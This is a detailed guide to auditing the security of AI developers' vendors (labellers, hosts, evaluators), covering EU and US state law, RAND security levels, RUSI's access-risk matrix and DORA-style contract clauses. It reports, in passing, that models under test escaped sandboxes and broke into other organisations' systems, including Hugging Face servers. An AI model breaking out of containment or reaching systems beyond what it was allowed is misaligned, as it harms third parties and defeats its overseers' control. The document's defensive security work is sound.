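Reports differ on how many companies received security questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives the same total but doesn't separate the copyright questions from the security questions. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese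 companies were among the recipients.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

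In one of these cases, a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing partner, gave Anthropic's models real internet access when they were supposed to be working in a simulated network, KultureGeek reports. A security audit of Irregular might have found the error before the models encountered it, if the auditors had tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment. The Commission is nevertheless questioning Anthropic, because the Act places the duty on the company that provides the model. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how thoroughly a company must check an evaluator, but an investigation could show what the Commission considers adequate.

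People outside the Commission can't enforce Article 55, but they can report problems. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. The EU's whistleblower directive protects a company's employees and people who work for its contractors and suppliers, so a rater at a labelling firm who sees colleagues sharing passwords to an unreleased model could be covered.

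### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific than Article 55 about what a developer has to protect. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

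The word "modification" extends the law to tampering as well as theft. "External parties" would include a cloud technician who copies a checkpoint, but the law mentions them as a source of danger and doesn't ask the developer to inspect anyone. It also doesn't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them, even if millions of people use the model through a website. The EU code is clearer, because its protections last until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted.

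The law also requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but this concerns the evaluators' work rather than their security. Most of these duties do not apply to smaller developers. The legislature acknowledged in the bill (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025) that smaller companies' models may also pose serious risks in future and that more legislation may be needed.

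The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies concerned. If a developer's framework says it reviews every company that stores its weights once a year, and it skips a year, the Attorney General has a case. A commitment only to use strong access controls is much harder to enforce. The law may therefore discourage developers from making specific promises about vendors.

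New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the New York, California and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized", so a developer can probably use much the same wording about model weights in all three states.

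It is less clear whether New York requires an audit of the developer. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the state requires one independent audit when a company grows large enough to qualify. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says only that New York, like California, has no annual requirement. A developer should check the amended statute before deciding whether to budget for an audit.

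Two other California bills concern auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers that obtained certification some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. Either bill could make qualified auditors easier to find, but the proposals would not have required developers to check their labellers or cloud companies. Contract drafters should confirm that the legislature enacted these bills, and in what form, before citing them as binding law.

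### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for a safety framework and an annual audit start on 1 January 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the same thresholds as California's, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. (Its table dates the whistleblower duties to 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine dates them to 2027.)

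The framework must cover cybersecurity protections for the weights and the use of third-party evaluations, among other subjects. Each year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer is complying with its framework. The developer publishes a redacted summary and sends the full report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The law sets standards for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can bring a civil case.

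The law targets catastrophic risk. A version of the bill on the Illinois General Assembly's site, which predates the signed act, defines this as a model materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. WTOP News gives the damage figure as $1 million, which seems to be a mistake. A stolen model with dangerous abilities could plausibly contribute to harm on that scale, but leaked grading instructions probably couldn't, even if they greatly helped a competitor. An Illinois auditor may therefore give little attention to a labelling firm, even one with poor security.

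Whether the audit reaches a compute provider depends on the developer's framework. If the framework states that all copies of the developer's weights have the same protections, wherever they are stored, an auditor can't confirm this by testing only the developer's own servers and would need evidence from every company that holds a copy. If the framework covers only "our systems", the auditor may be able to leave out rented buildings. The act gives a developer good reason to obtain audit rights from its vendors before 2028, because its auditor will otherwise have to rely on the vendors' word. National Law Review also predicts that the law will change vendor contracts and the checks companies make before buying.

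### Company commitments and the White House accord

The large developers had published their own security commitments before these laws existed. The versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used in 2025 were unusually direct about vendors. For models that needed ASL-3 protections, Anthropic's standard for more dangerous systems, the company had to document how they would meet its security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. That would have covered a cloud company running the model, but it didn't necessarily require an inspection. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an auditor should use the version in force on the date under review.

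The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists supply-chain security and independent security audits among the controls for its more capable models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends levels of protection that follow RAND's scale but contains little about suppliers. Meta promised in its February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* to restrict access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts and to guard against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition would give Meta considerable room to decide that auditing a particular vendor was too expensive.

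Companies can revise these documents, and outsiders can't use any of them to demand a vendor audit. Since January 2026, however, California's Attorney General has been able to enforce a promise in a developer's SB 53 framework while it remains there. An auditor should therefore find out which of a developer's published policies is its legal framework and which are only statements of intent.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. An auditor appointed under it can examine what the company shows it, but can enter a supplier's building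 only if the supplier has agreed to it in a contract.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is protected | Are vendors named? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | No | European Commission |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Developers that sign | Unreleased weights and access to them | Yes: evaluators and contractors | The Commission; outside reviewers in some cases |
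| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | Unreleased weights | Only as outside threats or as risk assessors | California Attorney General |
| California SB 813 (bill, as introduced) | Certifying bodies and developers that seek certification | Safety of AI models | No | State-approved private bodies |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Quality and independence of audits | No | The state, through a register |
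| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Much as in California | Much as in California | New York Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Large frontier developers | Weights, through the developer's framework | Evaluators, as a topic in the framework | Independent auditor each year; Illinois Attorney General |
| Developers' own policies | The company that publishes each one | Weights of its most capable models | Sometimes | The company; California's Attorney General if the promise is in its SB 53 framework |
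| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety, through internal controls | No duty to check suppliers reported | An outside auditor, without legal force |

### Should the law require vendor audits?

The main argument for a legal duty to audit is that the developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. It loses sales to whoever has the copy, and it will spend on security in proportion to that loss. If the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear the damage, though they had no say in how often anyone checked the compute provider. Laws often impose a duty of care in this situation because the people at risk have no contract through which they could require one.

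A legal duty to audit would also give developers more leverage over vendors. A labelling firm with ten customers may refuse an inspection that only one wants, and a developer in a hurry will probably drop the demand rather than delay training. If all ten had to inspect, the firm would lose its business by refusing. Developers that already check their vendors properly would also no longer be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Anthropic's trouble with Irregular suggests that even a company with detailed security policies can miss a basic error at a partner.

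The most obvious objection is cost. If five developers use the same labelling firm, a duty on each of them means five audits a year of the same office. A law could let them share one report, but someone would have to check that it covers each customer's project, because the vendor chooses the scope of the usual assurance report. More audits also mean that more people know where a vendor's defences are weak, and that there are more reports an attacker could steal to find out.

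A duty to audit evaluators could also reduce their number. Many are small nonprofits or research groups, and a full security audit might use up much of the budget for a short test. Under the EU code, a developer may go ahead without a qualified outside evaluator if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none, though it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A costly audit requirement would make that exception easier to use. The public would then be slightly better protected against leaks from evaluators, but there would be less outside knowledge of whether the models are dangerous.

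The third objection is that companies would treat the audit as paperwork. TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed Illinois's audit requirement, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". It was objecting to audits of developers, but the problem is as bad for vendors, since no law defines adequate protection for weights at a labelling firm. Auditors without a clear standard tend to check what they can easily count, such as signed policies and completed training courses. Article 28 of the GDPR already allows audits like this.

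These objections apply to some vendors more than others. Compute providers that hold readable weights are mostly large companies that already pay for outside audits, and a theft from one of them would do the most damage, so there is a good case for a legal duty limited to them. The duty would have to specify tests, such as an attempt to copy a dummy checkpoint out of the protected network, or it would only produce more certificates. The case is much weaker for an evaluator that can only send prompts. The code's requirement of suitable security protocols seems about right for such a firm, provided the developer checks them.

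## Deciding which vendors to audit and how deeply

A large developer may have dozens of vendors and only a few people who can audit them. It should choose which vendors to audit based on what each one can do with the data or weights, for how long, and who would want to attack it. Many companies start with their biggest contracts, but contract size is a poor guide here because an unpaid research agreement with a university can put a full copy of the weights on someone else's machine, just as a cloud contract worth billions can.

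The work goes in this order:

1. List every vendor and the suppliers behind it.
2. Record what each one can read, change, copy or query.
3. Record where it has that access and when the access ends.
4. Name the attacker that the vendor's security has to stop.
5. Set the depth and frequency of the audit.
6. Define the systems, people, sites and period that the audit covers.

### Making the inventory

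The developer's official list of vendors is unlikely to be complete, so the auditor should build a second one from records kept for other reasons. Payment records show who sends invoices. The login system shows which outside email addresses have active accounts, and the list of API keys shows who can query an unreleased model. An evaluator who works for free will appear in the logins but not the payments. A developer that has signed the EU code should also have a register of every place where it stores weights. If a firm appears in one of these records but not the others, somebody should find out why.

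Each vendor then lists the suppliers that can reach the developer's assets. The list should include firms that can enter the building or connect to the network, even if they never receive a file. The attackers who exposed the financial information of 110 million Target customers got into the retailer's network through its heating and cooling system (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024).

For the second step, the auditor should again rely on the system's permissions, and should record reading and copying separately. A backup operator can copy an encrypted file but not read it, while an evaluator on a locked-down laptop may be able to read a file but not copy it elsewhere. "Change" includes fine-tuning, editing training data and editing the list of approved model files. Entries for administrators need an extra note, because many can grant themselves access they don't have today.

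The third step covers backups, crash reports, test transcripts and staff laptops as well as the main servers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still have weights on their laptops. A vendor's researchers may well do the same. The inventory needs to record both the day each vendor's access stops and the day it deletes its last copy, which can be months later because of backups.

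### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Once the auditor knows what a vendor can do, they can use the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published for RUSI in May 2026, to help work out what could go wrong. The team developed it in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. The matrix covers outside evaluators of closed models but not labellers, compute providers or government regulators, so an auditor has to adapt it for most vendors.

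Each column is a kind of risk. Model theft means getting a working copy, including by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Manipulation and jailbreaks have separate columns because only manipulation changes the model. Weaponisation means using the model to do harm, which Hurel and colleagues treat as an outcome of the other risks. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. The last two columns, stolen credentials and access that remains after it is no longer needed, can make all the others worse.

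Each cell contains a rating of HIGH, MED or LOW, or a dash where Hurel and colleagues considered the combination not applicable. HIGH means this type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be much harder without it. MED means the access helps the attacker meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism. LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
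|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | MED | LOW | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | MED |
| Reading model internals | HIGH | MED | – | MED | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Writing to model internals | MED | – | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Configuration | – | – | LOW | MED | – | MED | MED | MED |
| Training data | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | HIGH | MED | – |
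| Tools and connections | – | – | – | MED | – | – | – | HIGH |
| Compute infrastructure | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | MED | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to model internals is the riskiest type because it lets someone tamper directly with the model's behaviour. Write access has four HIGH ratings in their table, and no other row has more than two. Their scheme counts fine-tuning as write access, even at AL2, the middle level of their scale. But an evaluator usually fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer can delete afterwards. Fine-tuning endangers customers only if the altered copy can reach the servers they use, so the auditor should check whether those servers would load it.

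In the matrix, a labeller that queries an unreleased model falls under the first row, where theft is MED and reconstruction is LOW. Its grading instructions fall under training data, where reconstruction and accidental exposure are both HIGH. The instructions are therefore the larger risk, and an auditor who considers only the labeller's access to the model will miss it.

The matrix rates theft through compute infrastructure as only MED, which seems fair for an evaluator but looks too low for a compute provider, because a provider may have the weights on its own disks. The rating is based on what an evaluator can reach, such as the design of the servers or the specifications of the hardware and network. The only method of theft listed in that cell is a side-channel attack, in which someone works out secret data from physical traces such as a chip's timing or power use.

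A provider that can read the weights meets the definition of HIGH, since stealing the files would be much harder without access to the machines. The auditor should rate such a provider under "reading model internals" for theft and under "compute infrastructure" for everything else. The two HIGH ratings in the compute row still apply, and Hurel and colleagues describe infrastructure access as the hardest to detect and revoke.

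Adding up the ratings in a row won't produce a sensible score for a vendor. The ratings describe how much a type of access contributes to an attack before anyone applies controls, and one HIGH for theft can matter more than several for other threats. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and invite others to reclassify them as evidence accumulates. For now the ratings rest largely on expert judgement, some of it from companies with an interest in how much access evaluators get.

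### RAND's Security Levels

The fourth step is to specify which kind of attacker to defend against. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, then defines five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) by which group a system can probably stop. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks on a vendor with access to the developer's information. They then wrote a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures a system would need. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

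| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | An ordinary commercial cloud is acceptable; a log records who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Weights stay on servers and off laptops; the security team reviews every new supplier |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | No other organisation shares the machines; users reach the weights only through a restricted interface |
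| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Except for models in production use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

For a labelling firm, the step from SL2 to SL3 matters most. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A firm with hundreds of temporary raters could satisfy SL2 and still be vulnerable to theft by one of those raters, its most obvious threat.

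The levels cover only theft. A system could in principle meet SL4 and still let an evaluator plant a backdoor, so the auditor also needs the RUSI matrix. The levels also leave out training data and the developer's know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) fills part of that gap with five separate levels for protecting techniques and design knowledge, based on 44 methods of attack. Such knowledge can leak in a short conversation or from a screen a passer-by sees, so these newer levels suit a labeller's grading instructions better. RAND calls them descriptive rather than prescriptive, so an auditor can't use them as a pass mark.

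When RAND published its scale in 2024, it thought nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 and calls on them to protect their riskier internal models against at least the state groups that SL4 is designed to stop.

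The commentary also gives a reason to update the 2024 benchmarks before using them. By its figures, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows 21 days to install security updates on production systems. Even if the 10-hour figure is only roughly right, an opportunistic attacker now has plenty of time to get in before the 21 days are up. The auditor should keep RAND's description of the attacker and update the benchmark's security measures.

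The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a vendor that claims to be "SL3 certified" should explain who certified it and against what. The auditor should check each measure individually and accept an alternative if it stops the same attack.

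### Why a vendor with weights has to match the developer

Suppose a developer keeps its weights at SL3 and gives a copy to a host whose systems meet only SL2. The developer then has, in effect, SL2 security, because a criminal syndicate has no reason to attack the better-protected copy. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a distinct attack route and points out that thieves can use them however good the rest of the security is.

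The developer's claim to SL3 would also fail by RAND's benchmark. SL2 already requires suppliers to comply with the developer's security requirements, and SL3 requires supply-chain security "commensurate with the organization's security". RAND applies this to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. If the developer has published the claim in its California safety framework, failing to meet it could also create a legal problem.

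The rule applies to the weights that the developer claims to protect at that level. A host that runs only an old model the developer has already published doesn't need SL3. A vendor that does need SL3 doesn't have to bring its whole company up to that level, because the levels describe systems. For example, a cloud provider may run a dedicated cluster at SL3 and keep ordinary customers on shared machines at a much lower level. The auditor should check that the assessment covers the cluster the developer actually uses.

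A vendor that can't reach the required level has several ways to keep the work.

- The developer can replace the copy with access through an interface, or bring the vendor's staff into its own environment.
- The vendor can improve its security before the weights arrive. This is realistic if it lacks a few measures, but not if it would need to build a security team from nothing.
- The developer can supply a less capable model, if that is enough for the work.

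If none of these is possible and the developer still wants to go ahead, it should lower the security level it claims for that model. Leaving the claim at SL3 would mislead regulators and customers, and probably also the developer's own staff, who may then put more capable models on the same host. The developer may have a good reason to take the risk, for example if only one firm can do an urgent test. A senior person should then sign the decision and set a date for it to expire.

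### Depth, frequency and scope

Neither RUSI nor RAND sets an audit schedule for vendors, so the developer must use its own judgement. Three depths of audit are enough for most purposes. In a document review, the auditor reads the vendor's reports and lists and compares them with the developer's own logs. In a live test, the vendor's staff share their screens while the auditor picks accounts and asks to see what each account can do. In a site test, the auditor visits, interviews people and tries to get past the controls.

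A vendor that can read model weights should get a site test, however small the vendor is. A vendor that can change a model or query an unreleased one should normally get a live test, and a document review is usually enough for the rest. The developer should go one step deeper if many people share the access or if a fourth party also has it. It can use a lighter check if the vendor works entirely inside systems that the developer runs and tests.

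An incident or a new model, site, supplier or type of access should trigger a review, in addition to scheduled audits. Annual audits alone could miss a 60-day project, or leave a host's new building unchecked for nearly a year. Access lists need checking more often than buildings do. The EU code's six-month recheck of everyone with access to the weights is a sensible minimum for a host.

The scope should name systems, people, sites and dates precisely enough for a stranger to tell what the auditor left out. For example, it should list the cluster, the administrators' laptops, the backup system and the buildings that house them, rather than just "the vendor's production environment." It should also include contractors and night staff, who often have the same permissions as employees. The audit period should begin where the last one ended, because a check of accounts on one day in March gives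 no evidence about February.

Every audit leaves something out, so the auditor should write down each exclusion and the risk it leaves, but should never exclude a system that can open the model weights.

### An example with four vendors

A hypothetical developer claims SL3 for its newest model, which it will release in two months. The weights file is about 1 terabyte, and four vendors have some kind of access or will soon get it.

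- **The labeller** has 600 raters in two countries, whom it finds through a recruitment agency. They query the unreleased model through a web tool and follow the developer's grading instructions.
- **The host** runs the model for customers in two data centres and has readable weights for as long as the service lasts.
- **The visiting evaluator** sends five people to fine-tune the model for eight weeks. They use the developer's laptops and can't export the result.
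- **The evaluator with a copy** is a research group of twelve that studies models' internal activity. It wants the weights for 60 days on a server that it rents from a cloud company.

The first vendor to audit is the research group that will receive a copy for evaluation, even though its contract is the smallest. A theft from the group would do as much damage as a theft from the host. The group has no night security team and probably never expected to face a criminal syndicate. The developer hasn't sent the copy yet, so an audit can still prevent a theft.

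The host comes second because its dedicated cluster already has most of the SL3 measures, even though far more of its staff can access the weights and it keeps them for years.

Third and fourth place are harder to decide, but the labeller needs a deeper vendor audit than the visiting evaluator. The labeller has sensitive instructions on its own computers and 600 people who could leak them, whereas the evaluator works inside systems that the developer controls. The RUSI matrix would rank the evaluator higher because fine-tuning is write access. If the developer finds that a fine-tuned model could reach its customers, the evaluator moves above the labeller, and the developer should fix its own environment before the evaluator arrives.

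| Vendor, by rank | Depth of audit | When | Outside the scope | Risk that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluator with a copy | Site test of every account and machine that could open the file | Before delivery, once during the 60 days, and at deletion | The cloud company's staff and management systems | A cloud administrator could copy the weights from memory |
| 2. Host | Site test, including an attempt to take out a dummy file | Before first use, then yearly; access list every six months | Other customers' machines; the processors' built-in software | An attacker could get in through a neighbour or a hardware flaw |
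| 3. Labeller | Live test of accounts and exports, plus a visit to each main office | Before the first project, then yearly; account list every three months | Raters' phones and homes; the agency's systems | A rater could photograph the instructions, or an impostor could get hired |
| 4. Visiting evaluator | Document review and interviews; the developer tests the accounts itself | Before arrival and the day after departure | The evaluator's own office network | Someone who steals an evaluator's email account could ask for a new password |

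The developer can accept most of these exclusions if it addresses the risk each one leaves. It can split the grading instructions so that no rater sees all of them, and refuse to reset passwords by email. It can ask the host for evidence that the management system isolates customers from one another, although it can't inspect the other customers' machines.

The exclusion in the first row isn't acceptable, because it leaves out people who may be able to read the weights. The research group can't grant access to the cloud company's systems, and the developer has no contract with that company. The plan also conflicts with the SL3 benchmark, under which even authorised users can't read any copy of the weights directly. They must use an interface that makes copying difficult, for example one that releases less than 1% of the file's size in a year.

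The developer should therefore keep the file and give the group a machine in the developer's own environment, where researchers can study the model's internal activity but can send out only small results. The group may lose some speed and some of its own tools, but it moves from first place in the ranking to about level with the visiting evaluator, and the developer no longer has to inspect a cloud company it has never dealt with.

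## Writing the contract: audit rights, limits on use, breach notice and the end of access

The research group in the last example couldn't let the developer inspect its cloud company because the group's own contract with that company didn't allow it. Developers tend to discover gaps like this when they first attempt an inspection, and by then the vendor has little reason to agree to new terms. The time to negotiate is before the developer sends any data or opens any account, while it can still take the work elsewhere.

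The best available model for these terms is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), passed in 2022. Articles 28 to 30 set out how banks, insurers and other financial firms must manage their technology suppliers and what the contracts must contain. DORA gives an AI developer no rights over its own vendors, but the developer can copy the wording. Lawmakers wrote DORA mainly to keep financial services running when a supplier fails, whereas a developer mainly wants to keep its data or weights secret. The audit terms therefore suit model weights well, but the terms on ending a contract need changing.

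### Permitted purpose, people and places

A contract needs a single definition of the "developer's materials" it protects, covering weights, checkpoints, training data, grading instructions, passwords and keys, and the model's answers. Later clauses can then use that term.

The purpose clause limits what the vendor may do with those materials. An auditor can check a purpose such as "Grading answers for the medical project until 30 June". "Providing and improving the services" is too loose, because a labelling firm could claim that training its own grading model on the developer's instructions improves its service. The clause should also name the roles that may have access and where those people work. DORA requires contracts to list the regions or countries where the supplier works and stores data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. For model weights, the contract should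 list buildings, because a country is too vague. The auditor later compares these lists with the vendor's active accounts and asks some account holders what they use their access for.

If the vendor runs a model that can use tools, the contract also has to limit what the model can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The law firm Foley Hoag, in an analysis published on Mondaq, advises companies to require containment, a way to shut the model down and human approval for privileged actions in their AI contracts. A promise of "sandboxed testing" isn't enough, since OpenAI's models were in a sandbox too. The contract should list the networks the model may contact and let the auditor test, from inside the test environment, whether any others can be reached.

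### Copying, retention and distillation

The contract should ban copies the job doesn't require and limit how long the vendor can keep the rest, for example 90 days for test transcripts. These rules should cover backups, screenshots and altered versions of the model. The auditor can then search the vendor's storage for files older than the limit.

Distillation is harder to ban. Hurel and colleagues recommend strictly prohibiting "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation, meaning the collection of answers in a form suitable for training another model. But an evaluator needs transcripts to support its findings, and a labelling firm's product is a set of graded answers. A workable clause lets the vendor keep the records it needs for the job but forbids it from training any model on them or passing them to anyone who might. This ban should continue after the contract ends.

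Many contracts forbid the vendor to "reverse engineer" the model. A vendor could argue that training its own model on the answers isn't reverse engineering, because it never looked inside the original. A ban on training "competing" models leaves a similar gap, since a labelling firm may say that an automatic grader doesn't compete with a chatbot. The auditor should ask for a list of every model the vendor has trained since the work began, which will usually be short, and trace the training data for each.

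### The audit right

For services that support a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can also take copies of relevant documents on site if the documents are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier must cooperate fully, and its other contracts and internal policies can't limit these rights in practice. Without that last condition, a vendor could grant a broad audit right in the contract, then use a visitor policy to require 60 days' notice and keep outsiders out of the server rooms.

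Vendors dislike the word "unrestricted". A question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, called the wording "very troublesome". Vendors have a fair reason to object, because an inspection of shared machines could expose one customer's secrets to a rival. DORA lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights. An AI contract could likewise let the vendor withhold another customer's records but require it to prove the same point in some other way.

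The contract needs separate notice periods for scheduled audits and for suspected breaches. Two weeks' notice is reasonable for an annual visit, because the vendor has to make the right people available, but after a suspected theft it would give a dishonest employee time to destroy evidence. The public authority that oversees the most important suppliers under DORA normally gives notice but can arrive without it if a warning would make the inspection ineffective. A developer should ask for a similar right.

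In a weak audit clause, each condition sounds harmless. The customer may audit once a year, in business hours, at its own expense, on 30 days' notice, within a scope that both sides agree. The last condition gives the vendor a veto. A stronger clause might read:

> The Developer, or an independent auditor it appoints, may inspect all systems, records and premises that the Vendor or its suppliers use to store or reach the Developer's Materials, and may interview the staff involved. It may do so once a year on ten working days' notice, and at any time on 24 hours' notice if it reasonably suspects unauthorised access or a breach of this agreement. The auditor may test controls and copy relevant records. The Vendor may withhold another customer's confidential information if it provides other evidence on the same point. No policy or other agreement of the Vendor limits this right. The Vendor will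 correct each serious failing within 30 days.

A lawyer will need to adapt this to local law, and the developer should change the numbers to suit the vendor. For a host that holds readable weights, 24 hours may be too long.

DORA also requires the customer to decide in advance, according to risk, how often it will audit and which areas it will cover. If the service is technically complex, the customer must verify that the auditors have the right skills. Anyone who later reviews the arrangement should check whether the developer has ever used its audit right, because if it hasn't, nobody knows whether the vendor will give auditors access.

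### Assurance reports and pooled audits

Under their standard terms, large cloud providers often offer customers assurance reports instead of inspections. A provider with many thousands of customers can't let each of them inspect its facilities, and frequent visits would themselves be a security risk. But the report may not cover the cluster that holds the weights.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which fills in the details of DORA, offers a compromise by letting a financial firm use certificates and the supplier's audit reports but not rely on them alone over time. The firm must check that a report is current, covers the systems and key controls the firm identified, and includes a test of whether those controls worked. It must also be satisfied with the supplier's audit plan and the auditor's competence, and ensure that future reports cover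 the key systems.

The contract has to include the two remaining conditions, which are the developer's right to request a change in the report's scope and its right to carry out its own audit or one pooled with other customers. Without these rights, a developer that accepts assurance reports can't do anything about a report that leaves out its cluster.

In a pooled audit, several customers of the same supplier organise one audit together and either do it themselves or appoint someone to do it. The regulation also allows pooled security tests, including ones that imitate the methods of real attackers. Developers that share a labelling firm could appoint one team to check its offices, recruitment and login system. The team would write a shared report on these and a private annex for each developer about that developer's project.

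Developers in a pool are also competitors, so a lawyer should check the arrangement against competition law. The members must keep prices and project details out of the pool. They should also agree beforehand that everyone will hear about a serious weakness at the same time. Otherwise, one developer may withdraw its data while the others keep sending theirs.

### If the developer has little bargaining power

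The law supports a bank that insists on audit rights, and a supplier that refuses to grant them would find it hard to sell critical services to any financial firm in the EU. A public overseer also supervises the most important suppliers and can fine them for obstructing an inspection. Under DORA, the fine can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of €100 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

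A small AI developer has no such support. If it spends $200,000 a year with a cloud company, the sales team will probably send it the standard terms and decline to discuss them, but the developer still has some options.

- It can ask for the terms the provider gives to banks. A provider that sells critical services to EU banks must already have an audit clause that meets DORA, so it doesn't have to draft a new one. It can still refuse, but a smaller provider that wants the business may not.
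- It can propose clauses that neither side wrote. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 30 DORA* reproduces the provision that tells financial firms and suppliers to consider standard clauses from public authorities, along with a recital that mentions the Commission's clauses for cloud computing. The developer would have to add terms on weights and distillation.
- It can accept an auditor whom the vendor appoints. DORA allows this for the smallest financial firms if the auditor is independent and the customer can request information from it at any time. The vendor's choice of auditor is a weakness, so the developer should ask for a veto.
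- It can give the vendor less. If the developer keeps the encryption keys or offers only an interface to the model, it doesn't need the vendor's agreement to cut off access.

The last option is usually the best, because it works even if the vendor breaks its promises. It isn't available for a host that has to run the model, unless the hardware can keep the weights hidden from the host's staff.

### Access to logs

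The contract should list the events the vendor records, including every read of the weights, administrator logins, use of encryption keys, exports and changes to accounts. It should also state how quickly the developer receives the logs and how long the vendor keeps them. If the contract says only that logs are available on request, the vendor might delete them after 30 days, and a developer who requests them in June to investigate a theft in March would be too late.

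A developer with enough leverage should have the vendor send the logs continuously to a system the developer controls, so that an administrator at the vendor cannot erase the record of what they did. To check that the logs arrive, the auditor notes the time, logs in, opens a dummy file and looks for the event in the developer's copy.

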